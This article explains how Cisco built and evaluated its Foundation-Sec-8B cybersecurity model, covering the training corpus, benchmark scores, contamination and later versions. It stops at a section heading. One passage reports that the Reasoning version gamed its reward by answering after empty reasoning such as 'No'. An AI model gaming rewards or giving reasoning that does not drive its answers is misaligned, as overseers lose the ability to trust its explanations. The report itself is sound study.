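# Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B open-weight cybersecurity model

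## The April 2025 release and how the model was trained

Cisco released Foundation-Sec-8B, a language model for cybersecurity work, on 28 April 2025 at the RSA Conference, an annual security industry meeting in San Francisco. Its full name is Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-base-8B. Cisco's Foundation AI group built it from Llama 3.1, Meta's general-purpose model. It is a base model with eight billion parameters, and anyone can download it from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models.

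A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a text from the tokens before it. Training improves these predictions by adjusting numbers called parameters. A base model has had only this training, so it continues text but has not yet been trained to follow instructions or chat. Cisco used continued pretraining, which means training an existing model further on next-token prediction, with text from one field. The resulting model has open weights, so anyone can download and run the trained parameters, whether or not the training data and code are public.

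Two public catalogues come up constantly in this work. A CVE is a numbered entry in the list of known software vulnerabilities, and a CWE is a category in the catalogue of weaknesses that cause them. Heartbleed, a famous 2014 flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, is CVE-2014-0160, and its category is CWE-125, reading memory outside the permitted bounds. Cisco's model card, reproduced on Hugging Face's *Foundation-Sec-8B* page, uses that pair in a sample prompt to show how to work with a base model. The prompt lists five flaws with their categories, then describes a sixth and stops just before its category, so that the most likely continuation is the missing category.

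Foundation AI grew out of Robust Intelligence, a start-up that protected companies' AI models against attacks such as poisoned training data. Cisco completed its purchase of the start-up on 24 September 2024, according to an update in Cisco's *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024). Yaron Singer, the start-up's co-founder and chief executive and a former Harvard computer science professor, became head of the new group. The team had worked for six months before the launch, according to *Foundation AI*, the Cisco post that introduced the group.

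Jeetu Patel, Cisco's chief product officer, announced the model in a conference keynote. He explained the decision to open it up by saying, "The true enemy is not our competitor—it's the adversary." According to Converge Digest's *Cisco Launches Open Source Cybersecurity AI Model* (2025), Patel argued that defenders working at human speed cannot keep up with automated attacks, and that a small specialised model could run on one or two Nvidia A100 chips.

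Foundation AI, Cisco's security AI group, released a base model in April 2025. In its press release, Cisco (2025) wrongly called it the first open-source reasoning model for security, meaning a model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. In its own launch post, the group described the release correctly and promised the reasoning model for later that summer.

### The need Cisco described

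The main source on how Cisco made the model is the paper released with it, *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025). It lists several reasons why security teams had made little use of large language models. Clean public security data is scarce, so general models learn little about the field. Models also invent facts and perform poorly when new data differs from their training data. Commercial providers' safety guardrails interfere with legitimate security work, since a request to explain an exploit looks much the same whether it comes from a defender or an attacker.

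Singer told TechTarget for its article *Cisco, former Google, Meta experts train cybersecurity LLM* that security data is often in "bespoke languages" rather than natural language, and that it changes as new threats appear.

In the launch post, Cisco also cited control as a benefit. Many organisations cannot send incident data to an outside provider because of privacy or regulation, and some run networks with no outside connection. A model they can download and run on their own machines avoids the problem.

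Training on security text addresses the missing knowledge, and open weights address the control of data. Of the three needs, the one for fewer refusals is the least documented, since Kassianik and colleagues don't report how often commercial models refuse defenders' requests. A base model avoids this problem because it hasn't been trained to refuse. But it also hasn't been trained to answer questions, as Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* when they introduced the chat version four months later.

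Other security models came before Cisco's. WhiteRabbitNeo, later renamed DeepHat, was an uncensored family of open models for offensive security work, partly built on Llama 3.1. In February 2025, *PRIMUS* (Yu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the security company Trend Micro, described another set of models, also built on Llama 3.1 8B, and their training data. Google released Sec-Gemini v1 on 4 April 2025, but only to selected organisations (Burzstein and Tishchenko, 2025, *Google announces Sec-Gemini v1, a new experimental cybersecurity model*). Cisco's main advantage over the earlier open models was a larger body of security training text.

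### Why Cisco crawled the web itself

Kassianik and colleagues decided against selecting security pages from an existing web collection, which would have been less work, because the filters used to build such collections can remove useful security text. FineWeb, Hugging Face's cleaned-up archive of web pages, keeps a page only if an automatic language detector scores it at 0.65 or higher as English. Many security documents fail this test because they are full of code, abbreviations and broken sentences.

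One example is the entry for CVE-2016-6335, a flaw in MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. One sentence names the affected versions and explains, in ordinary technical English, that a remote attacker could obtain sensitive information. The rest is mostly timestamps, Debian package numbers and web addresses, one of which appears four times. A person in the field would call this a high-quality document, but the detector scores it below 0.65, so FineWeb's rule would discard it.

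The example shows only that the filter is bad at database records. Trend Micro's work is evidence that FineWeb isn't short of security text. Yu and colleagues trained a classifier to find security pages in FineWeb and collected 15.3 billion tokens, or 2.57 billion after removing duplicates. They then filled the gap that worries Cisco by adding about 559,000 vulnerability records directly, which came to only 98 million tokens. For their hand-picked sources, they also switched off two standard quality rules, one against lines without closing punctuation and one against curly brackets, because both are common in technical text.

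Crawling the web and filtering FineWeb were both workable ways to build a corpus, but nobody has published a direct comparison. Kassianik and colleagues did not train a second model on filtered FineWeb to test whether their own crawl was worth the effort. They say that current security models typically trained on fewer than 2 billion tokens, and that Trend Micro's corpus has nearly 2 billion. Yu and colleagues' own totals for the Trend Micro corpus add up to about 2.76 billion, which makes Cisco's a little under twice the size.

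### From 4 TiB of web pages to 5.1 billion tokens

The team collected data with a general crawler and a set of custom scrapers. The crawler started from a list of security sites, saved each page and added its links to a queue. It prioritised exploring one site before moving to the next, and it followed links only from pages that passed a relevance check, which kept the crawl from spreading across the whole web. The custom scrapers covered valuable sources that a link-following crawler handles badly.

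In *AI-Powered SOC*, a Cisco conference presentation, Maggi and Gioia (2026) put the scale of the training data at more than 160 million domains and 60 large security sources. They list the CVE and CWE catalogues, MITRE ATT&CK (a public catalogue of attackers' techniques), incident-response playbooks, cloud documentation and open textbooks.

The raw data came to over 4 TiB. After cleaning, just under 25 GiB of text remained, about 0.6%. Filtering accounts for only part of this reduction. It removed about 90% of the files, and much of the remaining reduction came from stripping menus, scripts and page code out of the files that were kept. This extraction step, which turned every format into plain Markdown text, took more computing time than any other part of the pipeline.

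The team first tried to identify security text with a list of about 800 security terms and acronyms, keeping any page that contained at least one. This method is fast and misses little, but it lets in many irrelevant pages that only mention a security term in passing. The team then trained a small classifier on 26,000 documents, half relevant and half not, using labels from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite model.

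On documents held back for testing, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.924. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of the pages a filter accepts that really are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant pages that it accepts. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and a perfect filter scores 1. Because the formula punishes imbalance, a filter can't score well by accepting everything or by accepting almost nothing.

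Gemini probably labeled the test documents too, in which case the classifier's F1 score of 0.924 measures agreement with Gemini rather than with a security expert. The score also depends on how common relevant pages are. A classifier that accepts 92.4% of relevant pages and wrongly accepts 7.6% of irrelevant ones has an F1 of 0.924 when the two kinds are equally common, but its precision falls to about 57% when only one page in ten is relevant. The crawler's relevance check and the keyword list would have raised the share of relevant pages before the classifier ran, but Kassianik and colleagues do not report how much of the final corpus is off-topic.

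The team checked its other filters and found the same problem it had seen in FineWeb. It drew 1,000 documents at random from the raw data, had a large language model label each one for quality and relevance, and compared each filter's results with those labels. Some of the standard rules for spotting junk threw out pages from the CVE and ATT&CK databases. A well-known quality filter removed an ATT&CK page on how attackers read passwords out of a running Linux program's memory, which is useful because it contains file paths and a search command. The team dropped most of these rules.

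The last steps prepared the text for training:

- **Deduplication.** The team removed repeated paragraphs with a Bloom filter, a compact record of what has already gone by. It never misses a true repeat of an item it has stored, though it occasionally mistakes something new for a repeat.
- **Personal data.** They filtered out information that could identify private individuals.
- **Extra weight.** They repeated high-quality text on attackers' tactics, techniques and procedures, so that the model would see it more often. They do not say how many times.

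Deduplication probably mattered a lot. Yu and colleagues tested it on their own data by training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 0.23 billion tokens of deduplicated security text and, separately, on the same amount with the duplicates left in. The model trained on deduplicated text did clearly better on their multiple-choice security questions.

Cisco ended up with 5.1 billion tokens. It trained on 99% of them and held back 1% for testing. The total appears to include the extra copies of attacker-technique text, so the amount of distinct text is somewhat smaller.

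### The training run

Kassianik and colleagues report that they packed documents end to end into sequences of 4,096 tokens to avoid wasting computation on padding. They used AdamW, the usual algorithm for adjusting a language model's parameters, with a cosine schedule, which shrinks the adjustments along a smooth curve as training goes on. They ran the training with DeepSpeed, software that spreads the work over many machines. In the model card, Cisco adds that it used its own machines and that the data stops at 10 April 2025, eighteen days before the release.

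The training run was small by the standards of the field, and most of the effort evidently went into the data. Under a common rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, one pass over the data takes roughly 2.4 × 10²⁰ operations. A single A100 running at 40% of its peak speed would need about three weeks, and a modest cluster would need a day or two.

The description omits too much for anyone to repeat the training run from it. Kassianik and colleagues don't give the learning rate, batch size, number of passes over the data, number of chips or training time. The learning rate is the most serious omission because it sets how far each step moves the parameters. In continued pretraining, it largely determines the tradeoff between learning the new field and damaging what the model already knew. Cisco said in the launch post that it planned to open-source the training pipeline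 "in the near future", which would have settled most of these questions.

They also don't mention mixing in general text, which researchers often do to limit catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge when a model trains on new material. Yu and colleagues note this benefit when they explain how strictly they filtered FineWeb. Cisco's team wrote that they wanted a dataset of only security documents, so they probably left out general text on purpose, although some will have slipped through the filters. The model's score on a test of general knowledge fell slightly, which is consistent with this reading but doesn't prove it.

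### Five, seven or eight billion tokens

Cisco staff have since given other figures for the model's training data. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) states twice that Foundation-Sec-8B was trained on 8 billion tokens, citing the April 2025 paper. About a month later, Maggi and Gioia gave 7 billion. Figures for the raw data also vary. In Cisco's *RSA 2025* (2025), a blog post from the week of the conference, Patel wrote of 5 billion tokens distilled from 900 billion. Singer's figure for the starting pool, in TechTarget and in Techzine's *Cisco launches Foundation AI and introduces open-source security AI model* (2025), was 200 billion.

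| Source | Date | Training tokens | Raw material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kassianik and colleagues | April 2025 | 5.1 billion | over 4 TiB |
| Cisco (Patel) | April 2025 | 5 billion | 900 billion tokens |
| TechTarget (Singer) | April 2025 | 5 billion | 200 billion tokens |
| Yang and colleagues | January 2026 | 8 billion | not stated |
| Maggi and Gioia | early 2026 | 7 billion | over 4 TiB |

Patel's figure of 900 billion tokens is consistent with the technical report. At about five bytes per token, 4 TiB of text, including page code, is about 880 billion tokens. Singer's figure of 200 billion may have been counted partway through the cleaning, but this is a guess.

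Yang and colleagues use the 8 billion figure twice without explaining it. They might be counting the corpus before deduplication. The April paper's text gives 25 GiB as the size before deduplication, but its flow chart gives it as the size after. Cisco might also have retrained the model on more data without announcing it, though then the citation to the April paper would be wrong. Or somebody may have confused the token count with the model's eight billion parameters. No public source establishes which explanation is correct. The 5.1 billion figure is the best supported, because it comes from the April paper, which describes the pipeline step by step, and because Cisco repeated it in the model card.

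Yang and colleagues also call the data "proprietary", while the model card describes it as collected from public sources on the web. Both can be true if Cisco owns the collection but not the pages in it.

### "Designed from the ground up"

Cisco's launch post said the model "isn't a general-purpose model retrofitted for security" and was "designed from the ground up" for the field, but the next sentence begins "Built with Llama". Patel also used the phrase "from the ground up" that week, and Maggi and Gioia were still using it in 2026, on a slide that also names Llama 3.1 8B as the starting point.

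The phrase is wrong as a description of the model. Meta designed the architecture and trained the parameters that Cisco began with, using roughly 15 trillion tokens, about three thousand times as many as Cisco added. The model's command of English and most of its general knowledge come from that earlier training. When Cisco announced a private preview of the reasoning model in 2025, it described Foundation-Sec-8B as "a general-purpose foundation model retrofitted for security", which the launch post had denied in almost the same words.

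The phrase fits the data. Cisco built its corpus from scratch, with its own crawler, scrapers and relevance classifier, rather than filtering an existing one. But readers took the claim to cover the whole model. After a session with Singer, Techzine reported that the model had trained exclusively on cybersecurity data, which is true only of the final stage. Foundation-Sec-8B is Llama 3.1 8B with a short period of extra, specialised training, so the fairest way to judge Cisco's work is to compare the model with Meta's original.

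## The benchmark results Cisco published in April 2025

Kassianik and colleagues compared Foundation-Sec-8B with Llama 3.1 8B, the model it was built on, on four security tests and one test of general knowledge. Foundation-Sec-8B did clearly better on two of the security tests, about the same on the other two, and slightly worse on general knowledge.

### The five tests

Two of the tests come from CTIBench, a 2024 benchmark for cyber threat intelligence (CTI), which is information about attackers, their methods and the flaws they exploit. CTIBench-MCQA has 2,500 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The questions draw on security standards, the EU's data protection law, formats for sharing threat data, and catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK. In CTIBench-RCM, short for root cause mapping, the model reads 1,000 CVE descriptions and names the CWE behind each one.

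CyberMetric-500 has 500 multiple-choice questions, which GPT-3.5 wrote from standards, research papers and books. Human experts spent more than 200 hours checking the questions and answers. SecBench, released in December 2024, took many of its questions from a question-writing contest for security experts. Cisco used only its English multiple-choice questions, about 600 in total.

The general-knowledge test is MMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Kassianik and colleagues used it to check for catastrophic forgetting.

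Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so Cisco's team used only the two of CTIBench's five parts that it could adapt for a base model. It also rejected two security tests, SecEval and SECURE, because models of very different sizes get similar scores on them. On SECURE, for example, Llama 3.1 8B scores 83% and GPT-4o scores 90%. However, the team kept CyberMetric-500, which has about the same spread, from 84.8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 91.8% for Llama 3.1 70B.

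None of these tests measures the work Cisco recommended the model for, such as sorting alerts or summarising incidents. Weerawardhena and colleagues later grouped the questions in common security tests by topic and found far too many about application security, especially in CTIBench, and too few about security operations.

### One CTIBench-RCM item

One RCM item describes a flaw in Novel-Plus, a web application, that lets an attacker run database commands by sending specially written values for three parameters of a web page. The prompt ends with this description, and the model should continue it with the word "Answer" and a CWE number. A script searches the continuation for "CWE-" followed by digits. The correct answer is CWE-89, SQL injection. The model gets a point only for that exact number, and its final score is the share of items it gets right.

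This is an easy item, because the description includes the words "SQL injection" and the model only has to recall the matching number. Another item describes a stack overflow in a Tenda router. CWE-121 covers stack-based buffer overflows, but it falls under a broader category, CWE-787 (writing outside the permitted bounds), which itself falls under CWE-119. An analyst could defend any of the three, but only the one in the official record counts as correct. To do well on RCM, a model therefore needs to know how the records' maintainers usually label flaws, as well as understand the flaws themselves. It can learn these labeling habits by training on many CVE records.

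### How Cisco ran the tests

The team tested base models 5-shot, with five solved examples in the prompt before the question. It tested chat models zero-shot, with no examples and a short instruction about the answer format. It ran each test ten times at a temperature of 0.3, which allows a little randomness in the choice of each token, and reported the average.

Of the five tests, only MMLU comes with a separate set of example questions. For the security tests, Kassianik and colleagues took the five examples in the prompt from the test itself and changed them for each trial. They don't say whether they left those five questions out of the scoring. If they scored them, some prompts contained the answer to the question being tested. This could add at most half a point on RCM and one point on CyberMetric-500, and it would help Foundation-Sec-8B and the Llama base models equally.

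The different prompts matter more for the comparison with GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial chat model from OpenAI. GPT-4o-mini was tested without the five solved RCM items, which show a model the answer format and some typical labels. Weerawardhena and colleagues later tested Meta's chat versions of Llama 3.1 on RCM zero-shot. The 8B model scored 0.558 and the 70B model 0.623, about 7 and 9 points below the 5-shot scores of the corresponding base models. Chat training may explain some of the difference. But Foundation-Sec-8B leads GPT-4o-mini by only 6 points on RCM, so that lead is weak evidence that Cisco's model knows more.

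### The scores

Kassianik and colleagues reported these averages as the share of questions answered correctly. They gave MMLU scores only for Foundation-Sec-8B and its parent model.

| Test | Foundation-Sec-8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench-MCQA | 0.662 | 0.623 | 0.678 | 0.670 |
| CTIBench-RCM | 0.720 | 0.630 | 0.709 | 0.659 |
| CyberMetric-500 | 0.848 | 0.848 | 0.918 | 0.889 |
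| SecBench | 0.723 | 0.735 | 0.832 | 0.800 |
| MMLU | 0.593 | 0.617 | not reported | not reported |

Cisco's training raised Llama 3.1 8B's scores on two of the four security tests, by 3.9 points on MCQA and 9.0 points on RCM. Kassianik and colleagues report these gains as 6.26% and 14.29% of Llama's scores. The training made no difference on CyberMetric-500, and the SecBench score fell by 1.2 points.

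Other companies' models had already reached a similar level on MCQA. Trend Micro's Primus-Seed-8B scored 0.660 in Cisco's tests, almost the same as Foundation-Sec-8B. But it scored 0.622 on RCM, slightly below plain Llama. Cisco's model stood out from other open security models of its size only on RCM.

Google's Sec-Gemini v1 scored far higher on both CTIBench tests, with 0.863 on MCQA and 0.861 on RCM. But Sec-Gemini can consult live threat intelligence, so it may be able to look up a flaw's category, whereas Foundation-Sec-8B had to answer from its parameters alone.

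Kassianik and colleagues also mention one result from fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a single task. In Cisco's internal tests, a fine-tuned Foundation-Sec-8B beat Llama 3.1 8B by over 10% at identifying ATT&CK techniques in threat reports. This task is closer to real security work than a multiple-choice test, but they give no scores and don't describe the test set.

### Does it match a model nearly ten times larger?

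In its launch post, Cisco called the results "comparable with models nearly 10x larger" and said Foundation-Sec-8B "matches or exceeds" Llama 3.1 70B on core security benchmarks. The table in the post has only the two CTIBench tests. Foundation-Sec-8B beats Llama 3.1 70B by 1.1 points on RCM and trails it by 1.6 points on MCQA. On the two tests Cisco left out of the post, it trails by 7.0 points on CyberMetric-500 and 10.9 points on SecBench.

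Even the lead on RCM is too small to mean much. A test is a sample of all the questions its makers could have asked, and a different sample would give a slightly different score. For a score p on n questions, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.72 and n = 1,000, the margin is 0.028, or 2.8 points either way. The margin on a difference between two scores is larger because both scores are uncertain. The next table gives approximate margins for the score differences between Foundation-Sec-8B and each of the two Llama models, assuming the scores are independent.

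| Test | Compared with | Difference (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench-MCQA | Llama 3.1 8B | +3.9 | ±2.7 |
| CTIBench-RCM | Llama 3.1 8B | +9.0 | ±4.1 |
| CyberMetric-500 | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | ±4.5 |
| SecBench | Llama 3.1 8B | −1.2 | ±5.0 |
| MMLU | Llama 3.1 8B | −2.4 | ±1.1 |
| CTIBench-MCQA | Llama 3.1 70B | −1.6 | ±2.6 |
| CTIBench-RCM | Llama 3.1 70B | +1.1 | ±4.0 |
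| CyberMetric-500 | Llama 3.1 70B | −7.0 | ±4.0 |
| SecBench | Llama 3.1 70B | −10.9 | ±4.7 |

The true margins are probably somewhat smaller, because the models answered the same questions and tend to miss the same ones. But the 1.1-point lead could still be due to chance. We could rule that out only if there were no more than about 3% of questions that only one of the two models got right, which is unlikely for two different models that each miss nearly three in ten.

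Kassianik and colleagues report a standard deviation of 1.7 points across ten trials of Foundation-Sec-8B on RCM. This captures the randomness in the model's output and in the choice of examples, but not how much the score would vary with different test items, because all ten trials used the same 1,000.

Foundation-Sec-8B's gains over Llama 3.1 8B on MCQA and RCM are too large to be due to chance, as is its loss on MMLU. It performs about as well as Llama 3.1 70B on threat intelligence but clearly worse on broader security knowledge. In the technical report's abstract, Cisco claims a match only in "certain cybersecurity-specific tasks", which is more cautious than its launch post.

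### The launch post and the technical report disagree

Cisco published two sets of scores for the same tests. In the launch post, the RCM scores are 75.26 for Foundation-Sec-8B, 66.43 for Llama 3.1 8B and 72.66 for Llama 3.1 70B. In the technical report, they are 72.0, 63.0 and 70.9. The MCQA scores are also higher in the post, by 0.4 to 1.8 points.

The test settings don't explain the difference. Cisco's model card, as copied on Hugging Face, repeats the post's scores and lists the same settings as the report, 5-shot and temperature 0.3. Kassianik and colleagues also ran the tests at temperature 0, which removes the randomness, and Foundation-Sec-8B scored 72.4 on RCM, still well below 75.26. Cisco has not explained the difference, but the card lists "900+" RCM items rather than 1,000, so it may have dropped some items for one set of results.

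The gain over Llama 3.1 8B on RCM is about 9 points in both the post and the report, so the main finding holds. The lead over Llama 3.1 70B is less consistent, at 2.6 points in the post and 1.1 in the report, and both figures are within the margin of error. The report's figures are better to cite because Kassianik and colleagues describe how they got them and give the spread across trials.

Cisco also wrote in the post that the model stays "on par with Llama models" on MMLU. In the report, the model scores 2.4 points below Llama 3.1 8B, and the model card lists a "minimal drop" of about 2%. The loss is small, and Kassianik and colleagues call it consistent with earlier research on continued pretraining, but "on par" is still wrong. The claim is further off for Llama 3.1 70B, the other model in the post's table. Weerawardhena and colleagues later measured the chat version of that model at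 0.810 on MMLU.

### Could the model have memorised the answers?

Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a model's training data, which lets the model score well by recalling answers it could not have worked out. RCM is especially prone to it because its questions are CVE descriptions, which public vulnerability databases list alongside the correct CWE categories. CTIBench came out in 2024, and Cisco's training data includes CVE records and runs to 10 April 2025, so it could easily contain the test items.

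Kassianik and colleagues don't describe removing test items from the corpus. If the corpus did contain test items, they could account for part of the gain over Llama 3.1 8B, because the extra security text is the only difference between the two models.

Even if the corpus contains the descriptions, it may not pair them with the answers. The MediaWiki record that Kassianik and colleagues print as an example of their data has no CWE number. If Cisco's other CVE records have the same format, the model trained on many of the questions without their answers. However, security advisories often give both the description and the CWE number, and a broad crawl of security sites would have picked up many of those advisories.

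Weerawardhena and colleagues at Cisco later looked for contamination in ten public datasets that developers use to train chat models. They found 83% of the RCM items, word for word, in Trend Micro's Primus-Reasoning dataset, an overlap Trend Micro had already disclosed, and almost none in the other nine. They did not publish the same check for Foundation-Sec-8B's own training data.

### A test with newer vulnerabilities

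Cisco's best evidence against memorisation came in January 2026, from tests of the Reasoning version of the model. Yang and colleagues built a test called CWE-Prediction, which uses the same task as RCM with newer entries. Its 3,000 items come from 2025 CVEs and from GitHub security advisories published in 2024 and 2025. The Reasoning version scored 75.3% on RCM and 70.4% on CWE-Prediction.

A fall of 4.9 points could be a sign of memorisation, or the new test could be harder. A harder test would lower every model's score, so the other models' scores help to distinguish between these explanations. These are eight of the 17 models that Yang and colleagues tested.

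| Model | RCM (%) | CWE-Prediction (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.8 | 70.1 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 73.0 | 68.2 | 4.8 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | 75.3 | 70.4 | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 53.1 | 47.3 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 68.4 | 60.7 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.2 | 46.4 | 7.8 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | 70.4 | 61.6 | 8.8 |
| Llama-Primus-Merged | 66.5 | 55.0 | 11.5 |

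All 17 models scored lower on the new test, CWE-Prediction, than on RCM. The Reasoning version's score fell by less than most, while the other models' scores fell by an average of 6.9 points. Cisco's Instruct version, the chat model built on Foundation-Sec-8B, had a larger fall than average, and its lead over Meta's chat model shrank from 17.3 points on RCM to 14.3 on CWE-Prediction. Memorised answers might explain that three-point drop, but they can't easily explain the lead that remained.

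This argument has some weaknesses. Yang and colleagues call the new entries "previously unseen", but the 2024 GitHub advisories predate the base model's data cutoff, as do any CVEs from the first hundred days of 2025. They don't report separate scores for entries published after the cutoff. The Reasoning version also had further training on questions about CVEs and CWEs, which the April model didn't have, so its score partly reflects that training. They also didn't run the April base model on CWE-Prediction.

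### A model trained without the test items

Other developers have shown that a model can improve a lot on RCM without training on the test's own CVE records. Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026), in *MiST*, describe security models that the company Dream built from Alibaba's open Qwen3 models. They took several steps to keep test questions out of the training data:

- They deleted the CVE records that appear in RCM from their source documents, before using those documents to generate training text.
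- They avoided multiple-choice formats in the generated text, because most of their tests use them.
- They deleted any training example that shared a run of 13 words with a test question or answer. Together, these checks removed about 3.8% of the candidate examples.

Another group's 8B model scored about 74% on RCM, compared with 53.5% for the standard Qwen3-8B. Foundation-Sec-8B scored 67.9% under that group's own test conditions.

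A 20-point gain with the test records removed makes it plausible that Cisco's 9-point gain was mostly real learning, but it doesn't show that Cisco's data was clean. Ovadia and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can miss paraphrased questions, and they had no control over what Alibaba used to train Qwen3. They recommend testing security models on private questions and on material newer than the training data. For Foundation-Sec-8B, that would mean an RCM-style test made only of CVEs published after 10 April 2025, which anyone could run because the weights are open.

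## Later versions and outside tests, August 2025 to December 2026

After releasing Foundation-Sec-8B in April, Cisco turned it into two models that people can question directly, a chat version in August 2025 and a reasoning version in January 2026. Other research groups ran Cisco's models on tests they chose themselves. They found the same kind of gain on CTIBench-RCM that Cisco had reported, but little improvement on most other tests.

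### The Instruct version

Weerawardhena and colleagues built the chat version, Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, in two steps. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on prompts paired with good answers. They then used preference training, which uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled, to make the better answer more likely relative to the other. The team relied on synthetic data and used automatic checks to improve it. People also compared the model's answers over several rounds, and the team used the results to strengthen the preference data.

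The team relied on the base model for security knowledge and did not try to add more at this stage. Earlier research had suggested that teaching a model new facts during fine-tuning makes it more likely to invent things. The team had also noticed that including a lot of security material in the fine-tuning data made its security tests less useful for comparing candidate models.

The scores are in percent. In CTIBench-VSP, models rate a vulnerability's severity and score higher the closer they get to the official rating.

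| Test | Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTIBench-RCM | 69.2 | 55.8 | +13.4 |
| CTIBench-MCQA | 64.4 | 61.7 | +2.7 |
| CTIBench-VSP | 80.2 | 81.5 | −1.3 |
| CyberMetric-500 | 83.0 | 84.7 | −1.7 |
| SecBench | 68.5 | 72.3 | −3.8 |
| SecEval | 83.3 | 85.5 | −2.2 |
| MMLU | 60.2 | 67.9 | −7.7 |

Given the sizes of these tests, only the gain on RCM and the loss on MMLU are clearly too large to be due to chance. The gain on MCQA is borderline. Any one of the four small losses could be due to chance, but it is less likely that all four are. On RCM, the Instruct version also beat GPT-4o-mini (65.5%) and the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B (62.3%).

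*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2026; first posted in October 2025) describes CyberPal 2.0, a family of IBM models with 4 to 20 billion parameters. To prepare the fine-tuning data, the researchers started with 403,000 security questions and answers. A language model then rewrote the answers as step-by-step explanations, following expert-approved formats and drawing on documents and web searches. The 8B model, built on Alibaba's Qwen3-8B-Base, averaged 80.4% over nine security tests, compared with 64.7% for Cisco's Instruct version.

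That gap probably overstates IBM's advantage, because five of the nine tests come from the group's own earlier work and cover some of the same public catalogues as IBM's training data. A fairer comparison is between Cisco's Instruct version and the ordinary Qwen3-8B, since neither was trained on that data. Qwen averaged 65.9%, slightly more than Cisco's model, but Cisco's model led by 4.7 points on RCM and the two were level on MCQA.

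One of IBM's experiments supports Cisco's decision to publish a base model. Levi and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same data, one starting from the base model and one from the finished chat model. The copy that started from the base model gained 22.7 points on RCM, compared with 1.9 for the copy that started from the chat model.

### The Reasoning version

Cisco had promised a reasoning model for the summer of 2025 but launched Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning in January 2026, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on the 29th. The model's default instructions give its name as Metis and its release date as November 2025.

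Yang and colleagues trained it from the base model rather than the Instruct version, again in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning on about two million synthetic examples, which they produced with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each example contained written-out reasoning followed by an answer. Security questions made up over a quarter of the set, a clear change from the Instruct version, and maths and coding about a third.

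The second stage was reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. For each question the model wrote five responses, and a program gave each one a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if not. The method, called GRPO, compares each reward with the average of the group:

advantage of response i = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅) / 5

The standard form of the algorithm then divides by the spread of the five rewards. Before that division, if one response in five is correct, the average is 0.2, so the correct response gets +0.8 and becomes more likely, while each wrong one gets −0.2 and becomes less likely. If all five are correct or all five are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. A further penalty kept the model from changing too much from its state after the first stage.

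The program checked only the final answer, so the model could earn the full reward without reasoning. Yang and colleagues found that the model began to give correct answers after empty or nonsensical reasoning. In their example, it wrote only "No" in the space for reasoning, whatever the question. They add that GRPO favours short responses when all else is equal, which made the problem worse. In response, they added a format penalty that lowered the reward when the reasoning was missing, very short or repetitive.

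The penalty restored the written reasoning, but it checks only the form of that reasoning, not whether the model used it to reach its answer. Yang and colleagues present visible reasoning as a way for analysts to audit the model's conclusions. But the model could get at least some answers right without any written reasoning, so an analyst shouldn't assume that a sensible explanation is the real source of an answer.

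This table shows percentage scores for four of the models Yang and colleagues tested, on all ten of their security tests except CWE-Prediction. CTIBench-ATE measures how well a model identifies the attack techniques in a threat report, and CTI-Reasoning is Cisco's own test of multi-step reasoning.

| Test | Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.3 70B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
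| CTIBench-RCM | 75.3 | 53.1 | 54.2 | 68.4 |
| CTIBench-MCQA | 69.1 | 60.7 | 64.9 | 69.2 |
| CTIBench-VSP | 85.6 | 81.1 | 86.3 | 84.1 |
| CTIBench-ATE | 49.1 | 13.2 | 40.8 | 51.9 |
| CTI-Reasoning | 41.1 | 33.5 | 39.5 | 50.7 |
| MMLU-Security | 78.2 | 76.8 | 84.6 | 86.4 |
| CyberMetric-2000 | 84.3 | 85.1 | 90.3 | 93.0 |
| SecBench | 72.5 | 74.9 | 83.5 | 84.2 |
| SecEval | 84.8 | 83.2 | 88.6 | 90.6 |

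The Reasoning version had the highest RCM score of any model in the comparison, including GPT-5, and matched Llama 3.3 70B on MCQA. It was well behind the 70B model on general security knowledge, and behind Qwen3-8B too. If CWE-Prediction is included, the Reasoning version and Qwen3-8B each win five of the ten tests.

Reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement on RCM. The model scored 69.5% after the first stage, slightly below the Instruct version's 70.4% under the same conditions, and 75.3% after the second stage, reinforcement learning. Over that second stage, its score on CTI-Reasoning, which Cisco designed to measure reasoning, fell from 44.0% to 41.1%. The test has only 200 questions, so the fall could easily be chance, but there is no sign that reinforcement learning helped on it.

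### The RedSage team's re-run of the base model

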